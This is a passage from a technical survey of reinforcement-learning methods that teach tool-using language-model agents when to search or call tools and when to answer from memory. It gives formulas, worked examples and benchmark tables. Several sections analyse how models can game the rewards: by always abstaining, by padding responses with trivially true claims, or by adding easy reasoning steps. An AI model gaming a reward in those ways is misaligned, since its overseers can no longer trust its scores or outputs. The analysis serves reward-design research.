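HDPO keeps the tool advantage small, but it still divides by the standard deviation when comparing tool rewards. Suppose a group has exactly two correct rollouts, one with nine calls and one with ten. Their tool rewards are 1/10 and 1/11, or 0.100 and 0.091. The mean is 0.0955 and the standard deviation is 0.0045, so the tool advantages are +1 and −1. Any two unequal rewards give the same advantages, so a pair with no calls and ten calls would also get +1 and −1, as would A and B with one and three.

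The formula $1/(T+1)$ suggests that the designers wanted early calls to matter more than later ones. The first call lowers the reward by 0.5, and the tenth lowers it by only 0.009. Normalization removes this difference in size when all the correct rollouts make similar numbers of calls, but preserves it in a more varied group. For example, among four correct rollouts with zero, one, nine and ten calls, the last two get similar tool advantages of −0.87 and −0.89.

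The tenth call may have been a useful check or a retry after a failed search, so treating it as serious waste adds noise to training. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the lower bound on the noise in its updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

A fixed scale avoids the problem. If HDPO subtracted the mean of the correct rollouts' tool rewards without dividing, correct rollouts with nine and ten calls would get advantages of +0.0045 and −0.0045, while those with one and three calls would get +0.125 and −0.125. The designer would then choose one weight for these differences in every group. R², a method for rewarding individual tool calls, also uses a fixed-scale advantage.

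Leaving out the division for the entire reward is riskier. When Liu and colleagues did this with summed rewards for tool calling, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned about as much correctness reward as with GDPO, but 0% of its test responses had the required format. The format reward ranged only from 0 to 1, while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, so differences in format may have counted for too little. Using a fixed scale for the tool term alone would leave the accuracy advantage normalized as before.

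## How can training find out whether a question needs a tool at all?

OTC-PO and HDPO compare rollouts in which the agent was free to use its tools. If the agent searches in every rollout of a group, the group doesn't show whether the model could have answered from memory. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAAS* that such groups soon become the norm. By step 50 of training with an outcome reward, their search agent answered without searching in almost none of its rollouts.

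Training can test whether a question needs a tool by switching the tools off in some rollouts, so that the model has to answer from its own parameters, and comparing the results with those of ordinary rollouts. The methods below use this comparison to decide when to discourage a tool call, while KARL uses a similar test to decide when to reward abstaining.

### Four possible results

Chen and colleagues' method, Agentic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement (AKBE), samples 16 rollouts with search and eight without for each question. It then checks whether each set contains at least one correct answer and chooses a rollout for the model to imitate.

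| With search | Without search | Rollout to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct | None correct | The correct rollout with the fewest searches |
| At least one correct | At least one correct | A random correct rollout without search |
| None correct | At least one correct | A random correct rollout without search |
| None correct | None correct | None |

The earlier question about the hedge fund Baupost falls in the first row, the one about the album *Donker Mag* in the second, and the one about Arline Burks Gant, where search misled the model, in the third.

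GRPO trains on the 16 search rollouts with an ordinary outcome reward. AKBE adds a supervised loss that makes the chosen rollouts more likely:

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} - \lambda \sum_{q} \log \pi(y_q^* \mid q)$$

Here $y_q^*$ is the rollout chosen for question $q$, $\pi$ is the model's probability of producing it, and $\lambda$ is a weight set to 0.05. In the Curious group, A and B keep their equal advantages of +1. If all eight rollouts without search fail, the extra loss favors A. If one of them gives the correct answer, McComb, the extra loss favors that rollout.

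Chen and colleagues do not change the reward because they consider a reward for fewer calls too coarse. A model can earn that reward by making fewer calls on all questions, including those that need a tool, whereas a chosen rollout shows what to do on a particular question.

They also tried direct preference optimization, using the rollout with the most calls as the worse example in each pair. It did better than GRPO between steps 80 and 140 but collapsed after step 150. They suspect that training against the worse rollout gradually discouraged searching in general, because both rollouts in a pair often contain searches.

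### What each signal contributes

Chen and colleagues removed the signals one at a time and tested Qwen3-4B on multi-hop questions. Productivity is the number of correct answers per hundred calls.

| Training | EM | Calls per question | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.40 | 3.16 | 14.33 |
| AKBE | 46.86 | 2.60 | 18.02 |
| Without "only search succeeds" | 43.56 | 2.15 | 20.26 |
| Without "both succeed" | 46.50 | 2.92 | 15.93 |
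| Without "only memory succeeds" | 46.55 | 2.58 | 18.04 |
| With "only search succeeds" alone | 46.02 | 2.85 | 16.15 |

Without the "only search succeeds" signal, the model imitates only rollouts that answer from memory. Tool calls then fall the most, but EM drops below that of plain GRPO. A supervised loss can therefore suppress necessary calls just as a reward can, and AKBE avoids this by including that signal. The variant without it also has the highest tool productivity in the table, so choosing by that figure alone would select the least accurate model.

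The "only search succeeds" signal alone saves 0.31 calls, compared with 0.56 for AKBE. More than half of the saving can thus come from imitating short successful searches, without any examples of skipping search. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. For example, adding the "only memory succeeds" signal to this variant raised calls from 2.85 to 2.92, although the rollouts it adds contain no searches.

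Across all seven benchmarks, AKBE raised Qwen3-4B's EM by an average of 1.85 points and cut its tool calls by 18%. The largest gain, 4.8 points on Bamboogle, equals six of that test's 125 questions. The average gain on the other six benchmarks is 1.36 points.

Qwen2.5-7B may not have learned to rely much on its memory. Its average number of calls fell from 3.77 to 2.94 on multi-hop questions, but only from 1.05 to 1.00 on single-hop questions. An average of 1.00 suggests that it searches once by default. It could have skipped many of those searches, since Tang and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned model of this size answers 55.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly without any search.

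### Loss weight, old labels and training time

AKBE works only if the extra loss has a small weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 0.2, EM stayed above GRPO's, and 0.05 gave the best balance. Above 0.2, EM fell sharply. AKBE made fewer tool calls than GRPO at every weight up to 1, so the designer could not have detected the drop in EM from the call count.

Chen and colleagues recommend a weight of about one divided by the number of search rollouts, which is 0.0625 here. Their experiments support this value better than their derivation does. They estimate that balancing the gradients of the two losses requires a weight of about 1.3, but then use the much smaller value to stop the single chosen rollout from dominating.

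An offline variant of AKBE chose its rollouts with a model that GRPO had already trained, instead of testing the current model at each step. On multi-hop questions, Qwen3-4B reached an EM of 45.84 with 2.45 calls under the offline variant, compared with 46.82 and 2.60 under AKBE. The finished model can answer more questions without searching than the model can early in training, so its labels train the learner to skip searches it still needs. Up-to-date labels therefore add about one point of EM, but they are not essential for saving calls, since the offline variant also had a higher EM and fewer calls than GRPO.

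Even with the extra rollouts, an average AKBE step took 15% less time than a GRPO step, because rollouts without search finish quickly and the search rollouts became shorter as training went on. Early steps, before the number of search calls has fallen, still take longer.

AKBE also improved three other training algorithms, DAPO, GSPO and AEPO, although by less. It raised their EM on multi-hop questions by 0.36 to 0.55 points and cut 0.23 to 0.39 tool calls per question.

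### EAPO: tool-free rollouts inside the reward

In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) build the comparison between answering with and without tools into the reward. Their method, Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO), samples 16 rollouts per question and ensures that at least two use no tools by forbidding tools in the prompt and blocking any attempted call. All 16 belong to one GRPO group.

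The reward of a rollout with $c_i$ calls depends on two quantities:

$$\varepsilon_i = e^{-\beta(c_i - c_{\min})}, \qquad d = 1 - \text{share of correct rollouts}$$

$$\tilde R_i = \left[d + (1-d)\,\varepsilon_i\right] R_i$$

Here $c_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in any correct rollout of the group, $\beta$ is 1, and $d$ measures how hard the question is for the current model. A rollout without tools always has $\varepsilon_i = 1$. The original reward $R_i$ is the accuracy of the answer, or −1 for a badly formatted response. (The bracket multiplies that −1 too, so extra calls make the penalty for bad formatting smaller, which is presumably unintended.)

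A correct answer never earns less than $d$. If only two of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one keeps at least 0.875 of its reward, however many tool calls it makes. If 14 are correct, a correct one may keep little more than 0.125. The penalty for tool calls is therefore light while the model is learning to answer a question and grows as it improves.

In the Curious group, half the rollouts are correct and the minimum is one call, so A's reward is 1 and B's is 0.57. The advantages are +1.45 for A, +0.42 for B and −0.93 for C and D. If C's guess had been right, the minimum would be zero, and the advantages would be +0.20 for A, −0.45 for B and +1.49 for C. B's advantage under OTC-PO would be −0.07 in that case, so EAPO penalizes B's researched answer more than OTC-PO does after a lucky guess by C.

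EAPO also changes the advantage of individual tokens. In a correct rollout, it multiplies the advantage by 1.5 for the 20% of tokens in each turn that the model was least sure of. In a wrong rollout, it does the same for the 20% the model was most sure of, which penalizes confident mistakes more. The rule excludes the text of tool calls. It also excludes rollouts without tools, so a confident false guess like C's gets no additional penalty.

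The agents could search and run Python. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and average F1 on four multi-hop question sets, each followed by tool calls per question.

| Model | Method | Mathematics | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 51.7 / 1.13 | 36.3 / 2.54 |
| | EAPO | 55.0 / 0.97 | 42.9 / 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 60.2 / 0.96 | 46.8 / 2.87 |
| | EAPO | 63.5 / 0.99 | 51.6 / 2.08 |

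Across all nine benchmarks, Chen, Tang and colleagues report relative gains of 10.45% (about 4.7 points) for the smaller model and 7.27% (about 3.9 points) for the larger one. Llama3.1-8B gained 9.69% and made 24.59% fewer tool calls.

For the larger Qwen model, the entire reduction in tool calls comes from the question sets. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, is the best test of whether the model learned to avoid unnecessary calls, because it solved 90.2% of these problems without tools before training. Yet it still made 1.01 calls per problem after EAPO, compared with 1.08 after GRPO. The paper notes that existing benchmarks concentrate on hard problems and calls for one that ranges from easy to hard, but tool use hardly changed on the easy problems it did test.

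Removing the reward term raised tool calls on HotpotQA from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered F1 from 54.1 to 51.2. Removing the token weights instead lowered F1 to 51.4 and calls to 1.48. No experiment removed the tool-free rollouts while keeping the reward, so their contribution is unknown.

### SAAS: a label for each question

SAAS samples four rollouts with search and four without, then uses the results to label the question. If at least two rollouts without search are correct, the question doesn't need search. If none is correct but a search rollout is, it does. All other cases are undetermined. A correct rollout with $N_i$ searches then receives an additional reward of

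$$R_i^{\text{search}} = \begin{cases} -0.05\,N_i & \text{if the question doesn't need search} \\ -0.05\,(N_i - N_{\min}) & \text{if it does} \\ 0 & \text{if undetermined} \end{cases}$$

where $N_{\min}$ is the fewest searches in any correct search rollout. SAAS normalizes the two sets of four rollouts separately, so a correct guess without search never competes directly with a researched answer, as it does in EAPO.

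The two penalties have different purposes but almost the same effect. They differ by the same amount, $0.05\,N_{\min}$, for every correct rollout in a group, and subtracting the group mean removes most of that difference. If a correct search rollout did not search, $N_{\min}$ is zero and the formulas are identical. In the Curious group, A and B get +1.11 and +0.89 under the first penalty and +1.10 and +0.89 under the second. The tool-free rollouts mainly determine which questions are exempt from the penalty, namely those with exactly one success.

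The model first trains with an outcome reward, and the penalty starts once accuracy has stopped improving. Without this first stage, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model made 0.95 searches per question instead of 1.13, but its accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%. The labels also need updating during training, because the share of questions the model can answer without search changes. In a preliminary run, that share rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Setting the labels once before training lowered the final accuracy to 42.8%.

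Tang and colleagues measure over-search in two ways. The *question-level rate* is the share of questions on which the model searches, among those it can answer without search. The *step-level rate* is the share of all searches for which the model's own answer to the query agrees with the retrieved documents. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks, with GPT-4 judging accuracy.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Searches | Question-level rate | Step-level rate |
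|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 46.5% | 2.26 | 100.0% | 15.6% |
| | SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 60.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.94 | 100.0% | 15.4% |
| | SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 53.6% | 2.21 | 100.0% | 13.3% |
| | SAAS | 52.8% | 1.25 | 47.5% | 6.1% |

The SAAS results are the clearest signs so far of an agent that sometimes decides not to search. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B went from an average of 2.26 searches to 0.56, while its accuracy stayed at about 74%. But it lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, where it averaged only 1.30 searches for questions that take two to four steps. The claim that SAAS reduces over-search "without compromising" accuracy holds better for questions that need one lookup than for those that need several.

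### IKEA: probing once, before training

IKEA, a method from 2025, tests the model's memory only once. Before training, it samples answers without search and calls a question easy if at least one is correct and hard otherwise. It then trains on equal numbers of each, with the same reward for both. With $N$ searches, a correctly formatted rollout earns

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.6\left(1 - N/3\right) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0.05 & \text{if it is wrong and } N > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong and } N = 0 \end{cases}$$

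The first line favors answering from memory when that works. If the answer is wrong, the second gives a small reward for having searched. In the Curious group, the advantages are +1.30, +0.64, −1.01 and −0.93. D ranks slightly above C only because it searched, and a false answer after one search would earn the same. If every rollout fails, normalization turns the 0.05 difference in reward into full-sized advantages, which strongly push the model towards searching on hard questions.

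The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model reached an average exact-match (EM) score of 50.05 with 0.91 searches per question, compared with 45.00 and 1.85 for Search-R1. It also learned to search less on easy questions, averaging 0.67 searches on those and 1.14 on hard ones. The 3-billion-parameter model searched about once per question regardless of difficulty, averaging 1.05 searches on easy questions and 1.10 on hard ones.

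For the smaller model, removing both search terms barely changed average EM, from 48.41 to 48.56, but raised searches from 1.07 to 1.86. The search terms did lower EM on questions outside the model's knowledge. On the hard half of HotpotQA, EM was 20.11 with them and 25.59 without them.

The mix of training questions also affects how often the model searches. Training only on easy questions lowered searches to 0.49 and EM to 43.25, while training only on hard ones raised searches to 1.44.

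*ToolVision* (2026) also measures the need for tools once before reinforcement learning, for agents that work with images. It counts how many correct rollouts used a tool and how many answered directly, then rewards successful tool use on questions where tools helped. A correct direct answer to such a question gets neither a bonus nor a penalty.

### One lucky answer can count as knowledge

A single success is weak evidence that a model knows the answer. The table shows how often a question passes each method's test, depending on the model's chance of answering it correctly without tools. It assumes that rollouts are independent and that EAPO uses exactly two tool-free rollouts.

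| Chance of being right | AKBE, one of eight | EAPO, one of two | SAAS, two of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 19% | 5% |
| 30% | 94% | 51% | 35% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 75% | 69% |
| 90% | 100% | 99% | 99.6% |

A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so AKBE would nearly always treat the answer as known. Its loss would then train the model to imitate the lucky guess. The test also ignores how much searching helps. If one of eight rollouts succeeds without search and 15 of 16 succeed with it, AKBE still teaches the model not to search. According to the equation in *PRIOR*, the quantity that matters is the difference between the two success rates, which here is about 81 percentage points.

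Chen, Zong and colleagues defend the test with their own counts. Early in training, questions that passed had an average of 5.0 correct rollouts out of eight, and 63.4% had at least four, so most do seem to be questions the model knows. The researchers argue that the small loss weight limits the harm from the rest.

When Tang and colleagues lowered the threshold from two successes to one, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 43.1% and searches fell from 1.13 to 1.05, as one would expect if lucky answers were suppressing useful searches. However, raising the threshold to three or four also reduced accuracy, to 43.7% and 43.0%, even though a higher threshold exempts more doubtful questions from the penalty. Chance variation between training runs may therefore explain part of the difference.

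Another objection to the "only memory succeeds" case is that the model could learn to handle bad search results better instead of avoiding the search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) let agents search but removed every document that supported the correct answer. Every agent did worse than it had without search. MiniMax M2.5, for example, fell from 44.5 to 8.0. The paper concludes that a robust agent should discount uninformative results and keep a plausible answer. AKBE's rollouts for this case contain no search results, so they can't teach that skill.

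### Facts that change

All these tests compare the model's answer with a fixed reference, so they can't show whether a fact is still true when a user asks. If a model had memorized that Seth Klarman runs Baupost, training would teach it to skip the search, and it could keep naming Klarman after a successor took over. The search experiments can't reveal this problem because their copy of Wikipedia never changes.

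*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) shows that the need for search depends on the type of question. One system, GPT-Tool, answered every simple factual query correctly without searching. On trending topics, it retrieved fewer links than the other systems, and its answers covered an average of 51% of the relevant content, compared with 72% for GPT-Search.

Developers of deployed systems already treat the chance that a fact has changed as a separate reason to search. In system prompts extracted in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), they tell models to browse for news, prices, sports and other information that changes often. One prompt requires a search even before the model draws the current president. Under such instructions, a search isn't redundant just because the model could have answered correctly from memory.

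Models can sometimes choose sensibly which searches to skip. *CIVI* (2026), a test of questions about public services and regulations, found that six of the seven models it tested skipped searches selectively. But *BlindToChange* (2026) finds that agents rely on outdated assumptions when the wording of a request doesn't signal that a fact needs checking. It proposes training agents to weigh how likely an assumption is to be out of date against how much the answer depends on it. A tool-free rollout measures neither, so a reward based on this proposal would need questions whose correct answers change over time.

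## How can single statements and single tool calls be rewarded?

When all the tokens of a rollout share one advantage, rewarding a correct answer also reinforces any false statements made on the way to it, just as it reinforces B's needless third search.

Failed rollouts have the opposite problem. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to name the paternal grandfather of Charles Bretagne Marie de La Trémoille. The agent sensibly searched for the father first, found Jean Bretagne Charles de La Trémoille, and answered with his name. An outcome reward makes that search less likely, although the agent's only mistake was to stop too soon.

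A process reward can treat good and bad steps differently, but it requires a way to judge which statements are true and which tool calls were useful. Several methods judge each step but then average the results into one score for the whole rollout, so good and bad steps still get the same advantage.

### Checking each sentence against evidence

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered wrongly. Most of the errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), therefore checks the reasoning as well as the answer:

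1. A small verification model, HHEM-2.1, compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages that come with the question. A supported sentence scores 1, a contradicted one −1, and anything else, such as "Wait", scores 0.
2. The reward for a rollout is 1 for a correct answer, plus the average sentence score. GRPO turns this into an advantage $A_i$ as usual.
3. FSPO then sets the advantage for each sentence separately.

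The published rule for the third step has several cases, but they reduce to

$$\hat A = \begin{cases} |A_i| & \text{if the evidence supports the sentence} \\ -|A_i| & \text{if the evidence contradicts it} \\ A_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose C's reasoning in the Curious group has two sentences, one saying that the singer is Beyoncé and the other that Beyoncé was born in Houston. If the evidence covers both, the first scores −1 and the second 1, and C's reward is 0. If every sentence in A and B has support and D's single sentence is neutral, the four rewards are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and C's advantage is −1. The false sentence keeps the −1, while the true one gets +1 even though it doesn't help answer the question.

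The size of the correction depends on the rollout, not on how serious the error is. A false sentence in a rollout with an average reward gets almost no penalty, because $|A_i|$ is close to zero. Li and Ng write that any supported or contradicted sentence receives a learning signal even if the answer is wrong, but their formula gives no signal when all the rewards in a group are equal.

Training used this method on 2,000 multi-hop questions and ordinary GRPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The models did not call tools. TruthfulQA and the Chinese test HalluQA measure the percentage of answers that a judge model rates as truthful. In HaluEval-QA, the model must pick the correct one of two answers.

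| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These figures compare FSPO with untrained models, so they include the ordinary benefits of training. Much of the gain in mathematics comes from training on mathematics problems. On HaluEval-QA, picking answers at random would score 50%, and the instruct models started well below that. This suggests that they often failed to give a usable choice, so part of their gain may come from learning to give one.

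In a fairer comparison, with GRPO on the same data, FSPO scored higher on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA throughout training. It also scored higher than a version that used the factuality reward without changing the advantages of individual sentences. Its responses were about as long as GRPO's, so it did not raise its score by padding the reasoning with safe facts. With 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000, the HaluEval-QA score did not improve further and the MATH-500 score fell.

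FSPO needs trustworthy passages for every training question. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) criticizes this reliance on external knowledge and instead proposes checking whether a model's steps are consistent with one another.

### All or nothing for the whole response

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) also checks statements against evidence, but gives the whole response a single reward. This binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if the response contains no contradiction with the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise.

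Before training, a web search collects up to ten pages for each prompt. During training, a retriever picks the eight chunks of those pages most relevant to each response, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks in a single pass whether the response contradicts them. The model being trained has no search tool, so retrieval is used only to compute the reward.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer. In the Curious group, A, B and D get +0.58 each and C gets −1.73. A model could therefore earn the maximum by always abstaining, and the KL term is the main protection against this. In theory, the best policy under this reward multiplies the original probability of every response that earns 1 by the same factor, and if the KL weight is small, it almost eliminates all other responses. If the original model answers a question correctly 50% of the time, answers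 wrongly 45% and abstains 5%, the trained model should answer correctly 91% of the time and abstain 9%. If the original model is never right, the trained model should always abstain.

The measured behavior comes fairly close to this. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and correct ones from about 49% to 44%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so training had not erased the model's knowledge.

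The main baseline was VeriScore, which splits a response into claims and rewards the share that the evidence supports. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval compares the general quality of responses, and the last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Reward | False claims in long responses | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten general tests |
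|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

A model can inflate its share of supported claims by adding true but irrelevant ones. A response with nine true claims and one false one scores 0.9, and ten more true claims raise the score to 0.95. Chen and colleagues found that the VeriScore model drifted towards vague, trivially true statements. The binary reward gives the example response 0 with or without the added claims, because one claim is false.

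But the binary reward favors responses with fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, a response with 20 claims has a 36% chance of being free of errors, and one with 10 has a 60% chance. After training, the model's biographies contained 13.6 claims on average, down from 30.0. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the lost claims were false. With a weaker KL term, however, one run ended up producing short, uninformative responses.

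Other skills held up partly because the researchers stopped training whenever a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general test. The 8-billion-parameter model's largest loss on an instruction-following test was small, from 87.2 to 85.2 on IFEval. The 4-billion-parameter model's average over the ten tests fell from 58.7 to 58.2.

The reward also gives full marks to a false claim if the stored pages don't mention its subject, so it doesn't discourage a model from making claims that can't be checked against those pages.

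### Did the model already know the answer?

For tool calls, truth isn't the right criterion, since a useless search can return perfectly true passages. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, test whether the model could have done without each search. They make the agent write its reasoning as a series of marked steps, each with or without a search, and examine every step during training:

- For a search step, they give the query to the model as a separate question. If GPT-4.1 mini finds that the answer means the same as the conclusion the agent drew from its search, the step counts as over-search.
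- For a step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks the facts and the logic. If it finds an error, the step counts as under-search.

The reward for a rollout in the right format is 0.2 if the answer is wrong. If the answer is correct, it is

$$R = 1 + 0.4 \cdot \frac{\text{steps that pass}}{\text{all steps}}$$

If A's recall and its search both pass, and B's third search is the only step that fails, A's reward is 1.4 and B's is 1.27. The advantages are +1.11, +0.88, −1.00 and −1.00. The third search's failure lowers the advantage of all of B's searches, including the useful ones, because the verdicts are combined into a single reward for the rollout. B could also pad its rollout with three obvious but correct steps, which would raise its share of passing steps from two thirds to five sixths.

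HiPRAG may not flag B's third search, because it tests whether the model knew the information rather than whether the question required it. A model that doesn't know McComb's county would give a different answer from the one the search returned, so the step would pass.

In the Search-R1 set-up, with GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, HiPRAG raised accuracy from 61.2% to 67.2%, where an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. Over-search fell from 5.2% to 2.3% of search steps, and under-search fell from 43.3% to 32.6% of non-search steps. The larger drop in the abstract, from over 27% to 2.3%, uses a starting figure from earlier work that measured over-search differently.

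An experiment with PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model separates the two checks.

| Training | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step checks | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Over-search check only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Under-search check only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both checks | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from checking the statements the model makes without searching. Penalizing only needless searches made the model rely more on wrong memories. With both checks, the same model averaged 1.75 searches per question, compared with 2.45 for Search-R1.

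### Did the question need the call?

Before reinforcement learning, *Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps each question requires. Its agents answer questions about images and can crop the image, search for similar images or search the web with text. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the agent's early rollouts and turns them into a *necessary tool-evidence path*. Each step names a goal, a suitable tool and the information the agent has to get from the result. If the early rollout failed, Gemini fills in the missing steps.

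During GRPO, another model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, compares every call with the unfinished steps of the path. It decides whether the call pursues one of the goals, and whether the agent's next piece of reasoning contains the required information. For a path with $N$ steps, the process reward is

$$R_{\text{path}} = \frac{0.7\,H_{\text{info}} + 0.3\,H_{\text{goal}} - 0.3\,M - 0.1\,D}{N}$$

$H_{\text{info}}$ counts the pieces of information obtained, and $H_{\text{goal}}$ counts the goals pursued. The last two terms penalize calls that match no unfinished goal, counted by $M$, and repeated attempts at the same goal, counted by $D$. The total reward adds half of $R_{\text{path}}$ to the rewards for a correct answer and correct format.

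The penalty for repetition is mild enough to allow a sensible retry. If an earlier attempt failed to find the information, another attempt is penalized by 0.1 and gains 0.7 if it succeeds, so retrying increases the expected reward whenever the chance of success is above one in seven.

The rewards for the Curious question depend on which goals the path contains. If it has two goals, the singer and the birthplace, A earns nothing for the singer because it recalled the name without a call. If the path contains only the birthplace, B's first search is waste as well as its third. The table assumes that D's search pursued the birthplace.

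| Path | A, one search | B, three searches | C, wrong guess | D, "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and birthplace | +0.86 | +1.13 | −1.05 | −0.94 |
| Birthplace only | +1.21 | +0.75 | −1.10 | −0.87 |

With the longer path, the agent that makes three searches gets the higher reward. A fixed path therefore works better for information the model can't have in memory, such as a detail in a picture, than for facts it may know. The path also stays the same as the model learns.

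The trained agent, NTEP-8B, averaged 70.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.3% for the best rival agent, SenseNova-MARS-8B. It also made fewer calls per question than the rival, with 1.89 versus 2.54 on search tasks and 1.08 versus 1.86 on visual ones. The rival was trained differently, so an ablation gives better evidence of the reward's effect. An agent trained only for correct answers reached 69.6% with 3.11 calls, and one trained with the full path reward reached 69.7% with 1.55. On this evidence, the path reward halves the calls and leaves accuracy almost unchanged, although the answer-only agent had a smaller training set.

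In a sample of 300 rollouts per agent, the penalty for repetition reduced redundant calls from 13.5% of all calls to 1.0%. The most common remaining fault was choosing the wrong tool, at 14.5%.

### Did the reasoning depend on the result?

Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026), in *R²*, avoid both the outside judge and the prepared path. Their agent answers questions about images and can zoom in on a region. After each zoom, they compare how probable the agent's next piece of reasoning is with the actual crop and with three random crops from elsewhere in the same image:

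$$d = \ell(u \mid h, v) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \ell(u \mid h, \tilde v_j)$$

Here $u$ is the text the agent wrote after the zoom, $h$ is everything before it, $v$ is the actual crop and $\tilde v_j$ are the random crops. The function $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If the agent would have been about as likely to write $u$ after seeing a random crop, $d$ is close to zero and the call probably contributed little. The method flags a call as low-dependency if $d$ falls below a threshold, set at the 30th percentile of values from the first tenth of training.

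To save time, the method tests one randomly chosen call per rollout and applies the result to every call it could have tested. If one of four such calls is low-dependency, the rollout gets a penalty of 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which is right on average but noisy. On questions that a model reliably solves without tools, every call adds a further 0.5 to the penalty.

Like HDPO, R² compares correct rollouts only with one another. It subtracts each one's cost $C_i$ from their average cost $\bar C$ but divides by the maximum of four calls, not by the standard deviation:

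$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + 0.2 \cdot \frac{\bar C - C_i}{4}$$

A small difference in waste leads to a small adjustment in every group. Two correct rollouts with waste scores of 0 and 1 get adjustments of +0.025 and −0.025, and scores of 0 and 4 give +0.1 and −0.1. HDPO would give ±0.15 in both cases.

On seven benchmarks, R² made 12.39% fewer calls than plain GRPO (0.99 per question instead of 1.13), and its accuracy was 68.13%, compared with 67.98% for GRPO. Zhao and colleagues also sorted the test questions by comparing five attempts with tools to five without, which shows where each part of the method matters.

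| Training | Accuracy, all benchmarks | Calls where tools are unnecessary | Accuracy where tools help | Accuracy where tools harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.0% | 1.10 | 75.9% | 47.6% |
| R² | 68.1% | 0.97 | 77.2% | 61.5% |
| R², every call counted as redundant | 66.5% | 0.27 | 70.7% | 66.9% |
| R² without the dependency cost | 67.1% | 1.20 | 78.8% | 50.0% |

Counting every call as redundant removes far more calls but loses 6.5 points on the questions where tools help, so the dependency measure protects useful calls. The large gain on questions where tools harm is only about 23 more correct answers.

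With R², the agent still makes almost exactly one call per question in every category, including the questions that need none. The method removes second and third calls but hardly teaches the agent when a call is unnecessary, a limit that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. In another run, which started from a different model that seldom used tools, the agent stopped calling them entirely.

A well-chosen call can also have low dependency. If an agent makes the same useful call twice, each copy scores near zero, because the other copy stays in the context during the test. If a crop shows the decisive detail but the agent overlooks it, the method penalizes the call, although the mistake was in reading the crop.

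### Comparing third calls with third calls

Ma and colleagues train a separate model to score tool calls. DeepSeek-R1 produces search rollouts and labels each call on whether it made real progress and whether its arguments were reasonable. A call counts as good only if it meets both criteria. The Tool-call Reward Model, which has 3 billion parameters, learns from 10,000 labeled rollouts to predict the probability that a call is good.

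When the researchers normalized all these call scores together within each GRPO group, the model learned to make fewer calls instead of better ones, probably because it could avoid a below-average score by not making the call. To address this, they normalized the scores by turn, so that each call is compared only with calls at the same position, such as first calls with other first calls.

The table applies both versions to the Curious group, with invented scores.

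| Call | Score | Normalized together | Normalized by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, singer's birthplace | 0.9 | +0.91 | +0.71 |
| B, perfume | 0.9 | +0.91 | +0.71 |
| B, singer's birthplace | 0.8 | +0.56 | 0 |
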